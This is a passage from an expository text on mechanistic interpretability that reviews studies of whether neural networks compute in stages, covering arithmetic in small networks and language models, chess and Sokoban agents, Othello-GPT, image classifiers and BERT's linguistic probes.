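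In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a description that covers both methods. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says, for example, that we can identify any number from 0 to 90 by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime number such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but the networks do something similar. Each group of units responds to a set of answers that are close together on one circle, and the right answer is in the sets for all the circles. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number at which the sums wrap round.

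This "universal abstract algorithm" is much like the voting machine from the first section, which finds the one number that satisfies both a rule about size and a rule about last digits. McCracken and colleagues call it an algorithm, though someone looking at individual units might call it a bag of heuristics. It is also rather abstract, because a description that fits both the clock and the pizza has to leave out how the network combines the two numbers, which is what the dispute was about.

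*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar trigonometry in a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures. However, all these networks learned little besides modular addition, so their solutions may be unusually tidy.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, which includes many explanations of how to carry, but the main studies of how they add two numbers in a single forward pass don't describe anything like the school method.

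Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, do simple sums with two numbers. They used activation patching to find the parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama that mattered, and these parts alone accounted for 96% of its performance. In the later layers, they found that about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough for high performance.

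Most of these units followed narrow rules. For example, one unit active for 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules concern the size of one of the inputs, or a pattern such as both inputs being odd. Each rule adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one type of rule, though a 60% overlap between a unit's activity and the rule's predictions was enough to count as a match. When they switched off the units for one rule, the model lost more accuracy on the problems that the rule covered than on others. They concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

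In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a slightly later Llama model. They found that the models represent each number from 0 to 99 on a *helix*, like a spiral staircase. One coordinate rises steadily with the number. The others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, so two numbers with the same last digit are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10.

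To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on one sum and inserted the activations for a number from another sum. Inserting the full activations raised the score of the answer that matched the inserted number by 8.3 points on average. Inserting only a helix, described by nine quantities, raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in a random order, had no such effect, which suggests that the fitting procedure wasn't flexible enough to produce the result by itself.

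On their account, GPT-J adds by a version of the clock. A few attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the final position. The multi-layer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer. But the helix did worse than the statistical summary at multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5 without remainders, so GPT-J probably also represents something else about numbers.

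Lindsey and colleagues gave a third description, based on attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two main paths in parallel. One adds 36 to something near 60 and gets roughly 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for answers ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

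When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how people usually explain addition, and the model presumably learned the explanation from their writing. The graph shows no carry, so the reply isn't evidence of how the model added these numbers.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The three accounts mostly describe the same kind of process at different levels of detail. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity also rises and falls with a period of ten, so the helix's circle of ten could supply its input. A unit that responds to answers between 150 and 180 requires only the approximate size of the numbers. Claude's two paths are split the same way, with one for the last digit and one for the approximate size. All three accounts resemble the voting machine more than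 the school method.

The two accounts still disagree on one point, whether the computation has stages. In Nikankin and colleagues' account, the order of the rules doesn't matter much, and most of them contribute directly to the choice of answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that some layers produce a representation of the sum and later layers use it, which would be a stage. Their experiments do suggest this order for GPT-J. But in plain addition the sum is already the answer, so this stage comes after nearly all the interesting computation, and what remains is more like converting the answer into an output token.

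Addition is a better test when the sum isn't the final answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds six to eight, August's number, to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could have counted round it, much as the small networks do. Since no month is numbered 14 and 14 doesn't appear in the answer, the sum is an intermediate result, one that people also use when they answer the question by arithmetic.

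Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's units. They found that the model uses the same units for different tasks. The units fall into separate groups, each for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. These three periods can't distinguish 14 from 24, which have the same last digit, so the model must also have some information about size.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats this as a general algorithm, and as a reason to expect the model to handle additions it hasn't seen, as long as it keeps using the same circuit. That seems fair for small numbers, since units shared across tasks are much better evidence of a general procedure than a separate calculator for each task would be. But the units work by overlapping periodic patterns, so a procedure can be general across tasks without working like the school method.

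### Chess without search

Chess also has a textbook algorithm, called *search*. A traditional program goes through each legal move, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on. It then scores the positions it reaches and works backwards to find the best first move. For decades, nearly all strong chess programs relied on search.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to play chess without search. They used Stockfish, a very strong search program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion examples. The largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates from the current position. It plays by scoring every legal move and picking the best. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against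 people, but only 2299 against other programs.

This is good evidence that strong play doesn't require a program that searches, but it leaves open whether the network searches internally. Stockfish's search produced the training examples, and the network could predict its results either by learning a limited version of the search or by learning a huge number of patterns that tend to go with good moves. Both methods could produce the same ratings.

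In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's neural network without the search it is normally combined with. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could change what it represents about one square at a time. They used puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, so that simple patterns were less likely to be enough to solve them.

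Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations for the square where its second move would land with those from a slightly different position. The network often became much less likely to choose the right first move, while changing the activations for most other squares had far less effect. If the network considered only the current position, the square of its second move should have no special importance. The researchers also found attention heads that passed information between the squares of future moves and the square of the first move. A simple probe predicted the network's best move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

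The interventions show that the network uses the future move to choose the present one. But the puzzles were selected to require looking ahead, so the network may not do it in ordinary positions. Considering one promising line of play is also very different from comparing many. Diogo Cruz (2025) extended the work and found signs that the same network processes information about moves up to seven ahead and considers more than one line, though how it does so depends heavily on the position.

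So there is evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one, but not that it carries out the textbook search. Ruoss and colleagues' network has a different design and different training, so we can't assume it does the same, and its rating of 2895 is compatible with either possibility.

### Planning in Sokoban

The puzzle game Sokoban gives clearer evidence of planning. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse but cannot pull them, so one push into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

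In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play a game by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game. Its design does help with planning, however, because the network runs its layers several times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next.

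Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They trained linear probes to read this from that square's activations, and the probes worked well. They then changed the activations to represent a different route, and the agent usually took it, even when it was longer than the one it would otherwise have chosen. We should expect almost exactly this if the plan is a stage in the computation, and it is hard to explain if the plan is only a by-product.

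The researchers also saw that the plan tended to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time, and that the agent dropped routes that turned out not to work. When the agent had to wait before its first move, the extra runs through the network improved the plan, and it solved more puzzles. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) later traced part of this process to the weights of a similar network. Some weights extend a route by one square, and others send a negative signal back from an obstacle, which removes the last few steps and lets the network switch to an alternative.

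This is the closest match to a textbook algorithm in this section. The network recognisably searches for a route, although it works on many parts of the route in parallel, where a simple program would examine one possibility after another. The network's design may explain much of the match. It runs its layers repeatedly, so it can extend a plan a little on each run, whereas an ordinary forward pass through Leela has only a fixed number of layers in which to look ahead.

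### A board made of rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, written only as lists of moves. The network never received board positions, but it learned to suggest legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

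The textbook procedure is to set up a board and replay the moves in order, turning over discs after each one. This network can't do that for a long game because it has only eight layers, and replaying up to sixty moves one after another would need at least one layer per move.

The network does represent the board, though. Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, but nonlinear ones were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they changed the activations to flip a disc on the represented board, the network's suggested moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that couldn't occur in a real game.

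Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. Linear probes trained to predict whose disc was on each square got nearly every square right. A non-linear mapping had seemed necessary because earlier probes were trained to predict colour, so it is worth checking whether a probe targets the wrong quantity before making the mapping more flexible.

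In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), four researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, examined the network's individual units to learn how it works out the board. Many units seemed to follow very specific rules. Under one rule, roughly, if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then certain discs in that row now belong to the opponent. Many such rules together are usually right, although a single one can be wrong.

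In this network, a bag of heuristics produces the intermediate stage. Davies and Khakzar distinguish between interpreting what a network represents and interpreting the operations it performs on those representations. Here the representation is orderly, but the operations are not. We might have concluded that there was no intermediate level if we had studied only the units, or imagined a procedure that replays the game if we had studied only the board representation.

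Othello networks may not represent the board completely, either. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such networks to output the whole board. When the networks got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Training a network only to suggest legal moves puts little pressure on it to distinguish between such boards, so it may rely on a partial description that is good enough for its task.

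### Is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

A bag of heuristics counts as an algorithm on Marr's loose definition, but so does a lookup table, so it is more useful to ask whether the heuristics work in stages. The voting machine has no stages, but the Othello rules compute the board state, which later steps use to pick legal moves.

The arithmetic rules are somewhere in between. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish between *direct* heuristics, which raise the score of the answer itself, and *indirect* ones, which respond to one of the two numbers and often produce features for later units to use. An indirect heuristic may therefore contribute to a stage. We can test this by changing the heuristic's result and seeing whether the later units respond as they should, but not by counting the rules or noting that they are untidy.

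Untidiness does affect how useful a description is. The voting machine needs 500 rules for 10,000 sums. Llama's 3,200 important units for addition cover about half a million sums, since it can add any two whole numbers whose total is at most 1,000. The bag is far shorter than a table of those sums, so it captures something general about addition. But it is also far longer than the school method, and nobody could learn to add by reading it.

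A bag of heuristics can be an untidy algorithm with stages, or it can have no stages. Even a description that people can barely follow may be enough to predict mistakes. If the rule for answers between 150 and 180 is faulty, errors should be concentrated in that range, whereas a faulty carry would affect sums of every size. Such a rule also doesn't apply to sums in the millions, which the school method can handle by repeating its steps.

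## Do image recognisers work in stages?

There is no textbook procedure for seeing as there is for carrying digits, but Marr proposed something close to one. Egan describes his proposal as a sequence of representations, each making explicit some information needed for the next.

The sequence begins with the *primal sketch*, a record of how the light changes across the image. Sharp changes often lie at the edges of objects, but a shadow or a patch of paint can cause them too. The visual system uses the primal sketch to work out the *2.5-D sketch*, which gives the distance and slant of the visible surfaces relative to the viewer. Several processes contribute in parallel. For example, one uses shading and another uses the differences between the two eyes' images. The system then builds a *3-D model* of the object's shape that doesn't depend on the viewer's position, and uses it to recognise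 the object.

Marr's theory was about people and animals, but if image networks work the same way, we should find edges in the early layers, then the depth and slant of surfaces, then shapes independent of viewpoint, and only then the name of the object. Each result should also depend on the one before it. The test is a little unfair to Marr, since a network that labels photographs works from single still images, without a second view or any motion.

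### From edges to the rim of a cup

Some of the most detailed work concerns InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Convolutional networks apply the same small grids of weights at every position in an image, so they can detect the same thing anywhere. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as tabby cats and freight cars.

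Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied its units one at a time. They found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers, and detectors for wheels, floppy ears and dog heads in later ones. One series of connections leads from edges to something like a part of an object:

1. Units in the first layers respond to short edges at particular angles.
2. Units in the next layers combine these edges into lines and small curves.
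3. Ten units in a layer called 3b combine the lines and small curves into longer curves, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of the ten prefers a different orientation.
4. Units in the following layer, 4a, respond to more complex shapes, such as spirals. One responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

The weights show how the third step works. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a small-curve detector to a long-curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights in this grid lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The long-curve detector therefore becomes active when small curves line up along the path of a longer one. Small curves facing the opposite way make it less active.

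In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested whether these units respond to curves. When they adjusted an image's pixels to make a unit as active as possible, the result was always a picture of curves. They also drew their own curves, some of which raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the units showed clocks. By tracing which earlier units had contributed, the researchers found that it was responding to the curves in those photographs rather than to clocks.

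The most convincing test is in *Curve Circuits* (2021). The same group set the roughly 50,000 weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 builds curves from edges and lines. The hand-built units responded much like the real ones across a range of curves, although they were worse at ignoring colour and texture. This shows that the procedure the researchers described can detect curves, and gives their account more support than a few striking pictures could.

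The ten units left gaps in the range of orientations they covered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors that help fill these gaps. Researchers had missed them because each is a direction across several units rather than a single unit.

So edges, lines and curves seem to be real stages in how InceptionV1 detects curves. They are not perfectly reliable, since Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a unit's activity by several standard deviations. More importantly, nearly all these tests concern what activates the curve detectors, so they are much weaker evidence about whether the network needs curves to recognise a cup.

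### Recognising objects from small patches

A network can label photographs quite well without using the arrangement of their parts. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces *BagNets*, networks that cut an image into small overlapping patches, score each patch separately for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and then average the scores. Shuffling the patches would therefore not change a BagNet's answer.

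The photographs were 224 × 224 pixels. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, the right category was among the network's top five 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made neural networks popular for image recognition. An unmodified ResNet-50, the type of network Brendel and Bethge had adapted, scores about 93%.

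The patches that mattered most were sometimes odd. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding the tench they have caught. Since a BagNet only adds up evidence from patches, an image of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than an image of an actual bicycle.

This works like the voting machine, with patches in place of rules about size and last digits. Each patch still passes through many layers before it gets a score, so a BagNet may detect edges and curves within a patch. But it recognises images fairly well even though it cannot represent the slant of a large surface or the shape of a whole animal.

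Brendel and Bethge also found signs that ordinary networks work similarly to BagNets. They scrambled photographs to preserve local textures but not overall shapes. People found many of these very hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a popular network of the time, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In another test, they covered several parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If the parts contribute independently, the separate losses should add up to the combined loss. In VGG-16 they nearly did when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so they resembled BagNets less.

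### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape and texture against each other. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and to four networks. The percentages below leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture:

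| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, but it classified images by texture more than two-thirds of the time. Curves occur in scales and fur as well as in outlines, so a network can detect curves and use them mainly to recognise textures.

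The bias came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless for telling categories apart. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. A BagNet with patches of 9 × 9 pixels scored 70% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but 10% when trained and tested on repainted ones. ResNet-50's score fell from 92.9% to 79%. So whether a network needs to combine distant parts of an image depends on which images it has to recognise.

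Researchers still disagree about the original finding. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that forcing a choice between two conflicting cues is a poor way to measure what a network relies on. It suppresses shape, texture and colour separately, and concludes that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. This fits the BagNet results fairly well, because a beak in a 33-pixel patch is a small shape. The word "texture" may therefore have been misleading. The older networks seem to have made little use of how parts are arranged across the whole image.

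### A hierarchy of features is not yet a procedure

A list of the features that a network's units respond to in each layer does not show that the network works in stages. InceptionV1 has units that respond to edges in its early layers, curves in the middle and dog heads later on. This *hierarchy of features* is evidence of a step-by-step *procedure* only if the later units get their results by using the earlier ones, so that the network detects dog heads from curves and curves from edges.

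Three networks that label cars could all have units for wheels and windows in a middle layer but use them differently. The first checks for wheels below windows. The second adds a score for wheels to a score for windows, wherever they are in the image. The third recognises cars by their shiny paint and uses its wheel units only for bicycles. A researcher who looked only at what the middle units respond to would describe all three networks in the same way, even though only the first uses wheels and windows as a stage in working out how a car is put together.

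InceptionV1 contains a unit that works like the first network, responding to wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues read this from the weights, which are better evidence than a list of features because they specify what one unit contributes to the next. They also describe a four-layer circuit for dog heads, with separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. This is surprisingly orderly, since a network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

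But Olah and colleagues mention that eyes, fur and snout also affect the later head detectors without going through the left and right pathways. The obvious test of their account is to edit the weights and see whether the network changes as expected, but they left that for later work. Circuit studies of this kind belong at Marr's implementation level, according to He and colleagues, who think that an algorithmic account also needs a careful breakdown of the behaviour. That seems right here, because we know a good deal about how one unit drives another but less about which of these connections matter when the network labels a photograph.

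Some early results suggested that units with a clear meaning may not matter much. DeepMind (2018) deleted units from image networks and found that the easily interpreted ones, such as units that respond only to cats, were no more important than the confusing ones. Meta AI (2020) trained networks to have fewer units that respond to a single category, and the networks could still classify images well. These results count against treating a "cat unit" as the step at which a network recognises cats, but not against the curve detectors, which help recognise many categories. Deleting single units is also a weak test when a feature may be spread across many of them.

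An image network may well work in stages early on and settle its output by a vote at the end. The Othello network had the reverse order, with a messy set of rules first and an orderly representation of the board after them.

### Vision transformers

Many current image models are *vision transformers*, which cut the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and treat each patch as a token. Attention can move information between any two patches, even in the first layer, so the design does not force these networks to begin with small details. Some learn from labelled photographs, and others, such as Meta's DINOv2, learn without labels. *Multimodal* models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn to match pictures with text.

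In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,600 features from all three kinds by hand. The features followed the familiar order, with colours and lines in the early layers and objects in the later ones. The researchers also found a circuit that combines contrasts into lines and lines into curves, much as InceptionV1 does. The match isn't perfect, though, since one early feature responds to L-shaped corners only when they fall neatly inside a patch.

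Kim and colleagues also traced how a vision transformer recognises a Granny Smith apple. Features for the colour green dominate the first six layers. Features for round shapes appear next, followed by features for round fruit, and then a feature specific to Granny Smiths that lasts until the end. This looks like a procedure, and experiments gave it some support. By one measure, the circuits Kim and colleagues found could reproduce 94% of the network's preference for a category, compared with 30% for circuits of randomly chosen features. Removing a circuit's features from one layer reduced the activity of its later features by about 55% on average, compared with 36% for random circuits.

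However, the method makes it hard to tell a procedure from a vote, for two reasons. First, a transformer adds each layer's results to a running total, so a feature in one layer is usually still there in the next. Kim and colleagues found that strongly connected features often point in nearly the same direction. Part of the 55% may therefore be the same green feature disappearing from several layers at once, rather than a later step failing because it needed that feature. Second, they averaged each feature over all the patches, which made the circuits simple enough to read but discarded the positions of the parts, so a circuit for a BagNet could look just the same.

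Kim and colleagues' clearest intervention concerned freight cars, which often have graffiti on them in ImageNet. The network's freight-car feature drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. They removed features like the graffiti one for seven categories with this kind of problem. The network became better at telling real members of a category from images that contained only the misleading clue, and its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy barely changed. So the network had been using graffiti, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to fix it. But it used graffiti as additional evidence for a freight car, rather than as a step in working out the car's shape.

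*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests whether networks use the arrangement of an image's parts. It uses pairs of images made from the same pieces, arranged to show two different objects. A network that only counts pieces cannot get both right, and a BagNet scored no better than chance. Transformers trained either without labels or with text did best. They did badly when attention could carry information only a limited distance across the image, so they seem to combine distant parts.

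*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether vision transformers separate an object from its background by shape. Probes could read this separation from the activations of most models, and in several of them randomising the textures made no difference. The result held for models trained with labels, without labels and with text. *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025) reports that CLIP models rely on texture early in training and shift towards shape later. The texture bias reported in 2018 is therefore a poor guide to current models, though the probes don't show that a network uses the separation of object and background to name the object.

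A greater reliance on shape also doesn't make a network see as people do. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies small images altered so that a network still labels them correctly but people struggle to recognise them. The changes destroyed the texture but left many of the edges. On these images, the share of their original accuracy that vision transformers kept was 8 to 11 percentage points lower than the share a second convolutional network kept. It should have been higher if the transformers relied on shape as people do.

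### Testing whether a feature is a step

Suppose a network has a feature for wheels, and we want to know whether it uses this feature as a step in recognising cars. Showing that the car score falls when we remove the feature isn't enough, because the score would also fall if the wheel feature were just one of many that add to it.

A better test would be to move the activations that represent wheels from the bottom of a car to above the windows, leaving everything else unchanged. If the network checks that the wheels are below the windows, its score for "car" should fall. If it only counts wheels and windows, the score should hardly change.

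Researchers could also keep the wheel feature fixed while altering the wheels in the photograph. If information about the wheels reaches later layers only through this feature, the label should stay the same. If the label changes, the information must be reaching them by another route, like the direct connections in the dog-head circuit. A third test is whether the same feature does the same job for buses and bicycles, as the addition units in Llama did for different kinds of sum. As with the carry, researchers would have to determine which direction represents wheels before running any of these tests.

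Finding a small circuit that works by itself doesn't replace these tests. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that a circuit needed a median of only 5% of a network's connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a test of how well it could stand in for one category's output. Circuits for different categories overlapped by anywhere from under 1% to over 99%. Low overlap doesn't rule out one series of sketches shared by all recognition, because a network may have several sets of connections that do the same job, as the tiny XOR network did. Two circuits can share few early connections and still compute the same edges.

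### Marr, Gibson or neither?

The early layers fit Marr's theory well. Edges, lines and curves resemble the contents of a primal sketch, and the hand-built network shows that researchers understand how each leads to the next.

There is much less evidence for a 2.5-D sketch. Cammarata and colleagues describe layer 4a as the first in InceptionV1 to construct three-dimensional geometry, and Kim and colleagues found features for cues such as vanishing points in the middle layers of vision transformers. These are hints of depth, but neither finding shows that a network computes the distance and slant of visible surfaces, or that it needs them to name an object.

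There is even less sign of a 3-D model. The dog-head circuit, for example, detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then responds to either, so it doesn't seem to build a shape that is independent of viewpoint. Its method is closer to a rival theory that Egan describes, in which we recognise an object by comparing it with several stored views. Egan objects that people can recognise objects from new angles that don't resemble any stored view. But a network trained on over a million photographs may encounter few such angles.

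None of this helps Gibson much if, as Egan reads him, he gave representations no role in explaining how we see. Describing a feature as "graffiti" correctly predicted which mistakes would become rarer when researchers removed that feature. BagNets differ from direct perception as Gibson understood it, though they may seem closer to it because they do without surfaces and 3-D models. Gibson thought animals pick up relations that extend across the whole scene and persist as the animals move, whereas a BagNet uses tiny pieces of a still photograph and ignores how they are related.

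BagNets matter more to the necessity claim than either theory does. They show that a network can label most ImageNet photographs without Marr's later stages, so we can't infer that a network has those stages just because it recognises objects. Repainted photographs and visual anagrams are harder for a BagNet because a small patch is no longer enough to identify the object. A network that recognises them has to combine information from distant parts of the image, but it could do this without representing the depth of a surface.

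## Do language models work in stages?

Linguistics has something like a textbook procedure for understanding a sentence. The first step is to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The next is to work out how the words group into phrases, and which words depend on which. The last is to work out who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Engineers used to build language software in roughly this order, as a *pipeline* of separate programs, each of which took the previous one's output as its input. They designed that software to work in stages, but a language model learns mainly by predicting words, and that training doesn't require it to go through the same steps.

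### The classical pipeline

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT had learned the steps anyway. BERT is a transformer trained on 3.3 billion words of English, mostly to fill in missing words. The researchers trained probes to predict eight kinds of linguistic label from its activations. Each probe received only the activations for the words it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

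To find out where BERT works out a property, they trained a series of probes for it. The first saw only the word representations that enter layer 1. The next also saw the output of layer 1, the one after that also saw layer 2, and so on up to layer 24. If $S_\ell$ is the score of the probe that sees everything up to layer $\ell$, the *expected layer* for the property is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}\ell\,(S_\ell-S_{\ell-1})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}(S_\ell-S_{\ell-1})}$$

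Tasks can be ordered by the average layer at which the score improves, with bigger improvements counting for more. They came out in the traditional order: word classes, phrases, grammatical dependencies, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

The expected layer is an average, so it can be misleading. If a score rises by 10 points at layer 2, by 5 points at layer 11, and not at all anywhere else, the expected layer is (2 × 10 + 11 × 5) / 15 = 5, although nothing happened at layer 5. Tenney and colleagues also measured how much weight a probe gave each layer when it could use them all. This second measure showed the same general order, but most of the weight fell on layers 9 to 20, whereas most of the improvement on the first measure came in layers 1 to 7. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a probe can guess many labels early from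 shallow clues. It got 89% of word classes right before any layer had used the context.

Individual sentences often didn't follow this order. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. After the probes for roles identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, meaning the sports team. A strict pipeline can't revise the label in this way, because the program that labels names finishes before the program that assigns roles begins.

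John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) found a more striking kind of order in BERT with what they called a *structural probe*. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree, with links between words that depend on each other. In "the keys on the table belong to me", "keys" is one link from "belong", although three words separate them. "Table" stands right next to "belong" but is two links away, by way of "keys". Hewitt and Manning looked for a single linear map of the activation space, the same for every sentence, after which the squared distance between any two words would equal the number of links between them:

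$$d(i,j)=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations for the two words, and $B$ is the map. The trees built from these distances had about four-fifths of the right links, compared with about half for trees that link each word to the next.

A single linear map can memorise little of English grammar, so this is good evidence that BERT's activations contain something like a tree. It is weaker evidence that BERT works out a tree and then uses it. In the same year, Hewitt and Percy Liang showed how easily a probe's accuracy can overstate what a network represents. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and found that popular probes learned these labels well too. Comparing scores on real and random labels also changed which layer of ELMo, an older model, looked best. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate about word classes, but the gap between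 real and random labels was much larger for probes on the second. This is a problem for any claim about the order of steps that relies on comparing probe scores between layers.

Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence for the pipeline and judged it inconclusive. When they accounted for token position and the randomness of training, they found stronger regularities than those that depended on layers. They still thought BERT's organisation had a linguistic basis, but not one that a sequence of layers could capture.

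None of this shows which properties BERT uses. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested this by deleting a property from BERT's activations, so that a linear probe could no longer find it, and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much BERT depended on it.

For newer models, the best evidence concerns particular pieces of grammar. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B choose between a singular and a plural verb when other words separate it from its subject. They found features for the number of the subject, features for the kind of phrase in between, and features that favour one form of the verb. Because they chose the features by their effect on the verb, the circuit comes fairly close to the three-step algorithm for verb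 agreement that He and colleagues gave as an example. But it is a short procedure for one rule of grammar, and a model could have many such procedures without building a full tree.

### Recalling one fact through another

Two-step questions are easier to test because everyone agrees on what the intermediate result would be. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California and also suppressed groups of features one at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital were largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital but didn't affect the Texas features. The model seems to work out the state and the kind of answer separately, then combine them.

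The attribution graph's direct route from Dallas to Austin may reflect association, since the two names often occur in the same texts and a model can get the answer without representing Texas. The swap's success shows that the longer route matters on this prompt, but not how often models use it.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues tested whether language models work in stages. They gave Llama 2 models tens of thousands of prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether mentioning the song strengthened the model's internal tendency to name Stevie Wonder, and then whether strengthening that tendency brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him outright. For some kinds of fact, they found signs of both steps in more than 80% of prompts, but on average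 the evidence was substantial for the first step and moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

A follow-up study removed questions that models could answer by association, and counted only those where a model knew each of the two facts separately. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate result was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The same model may therefore do two-step recall reliably for one kind of fact and almost never for another.

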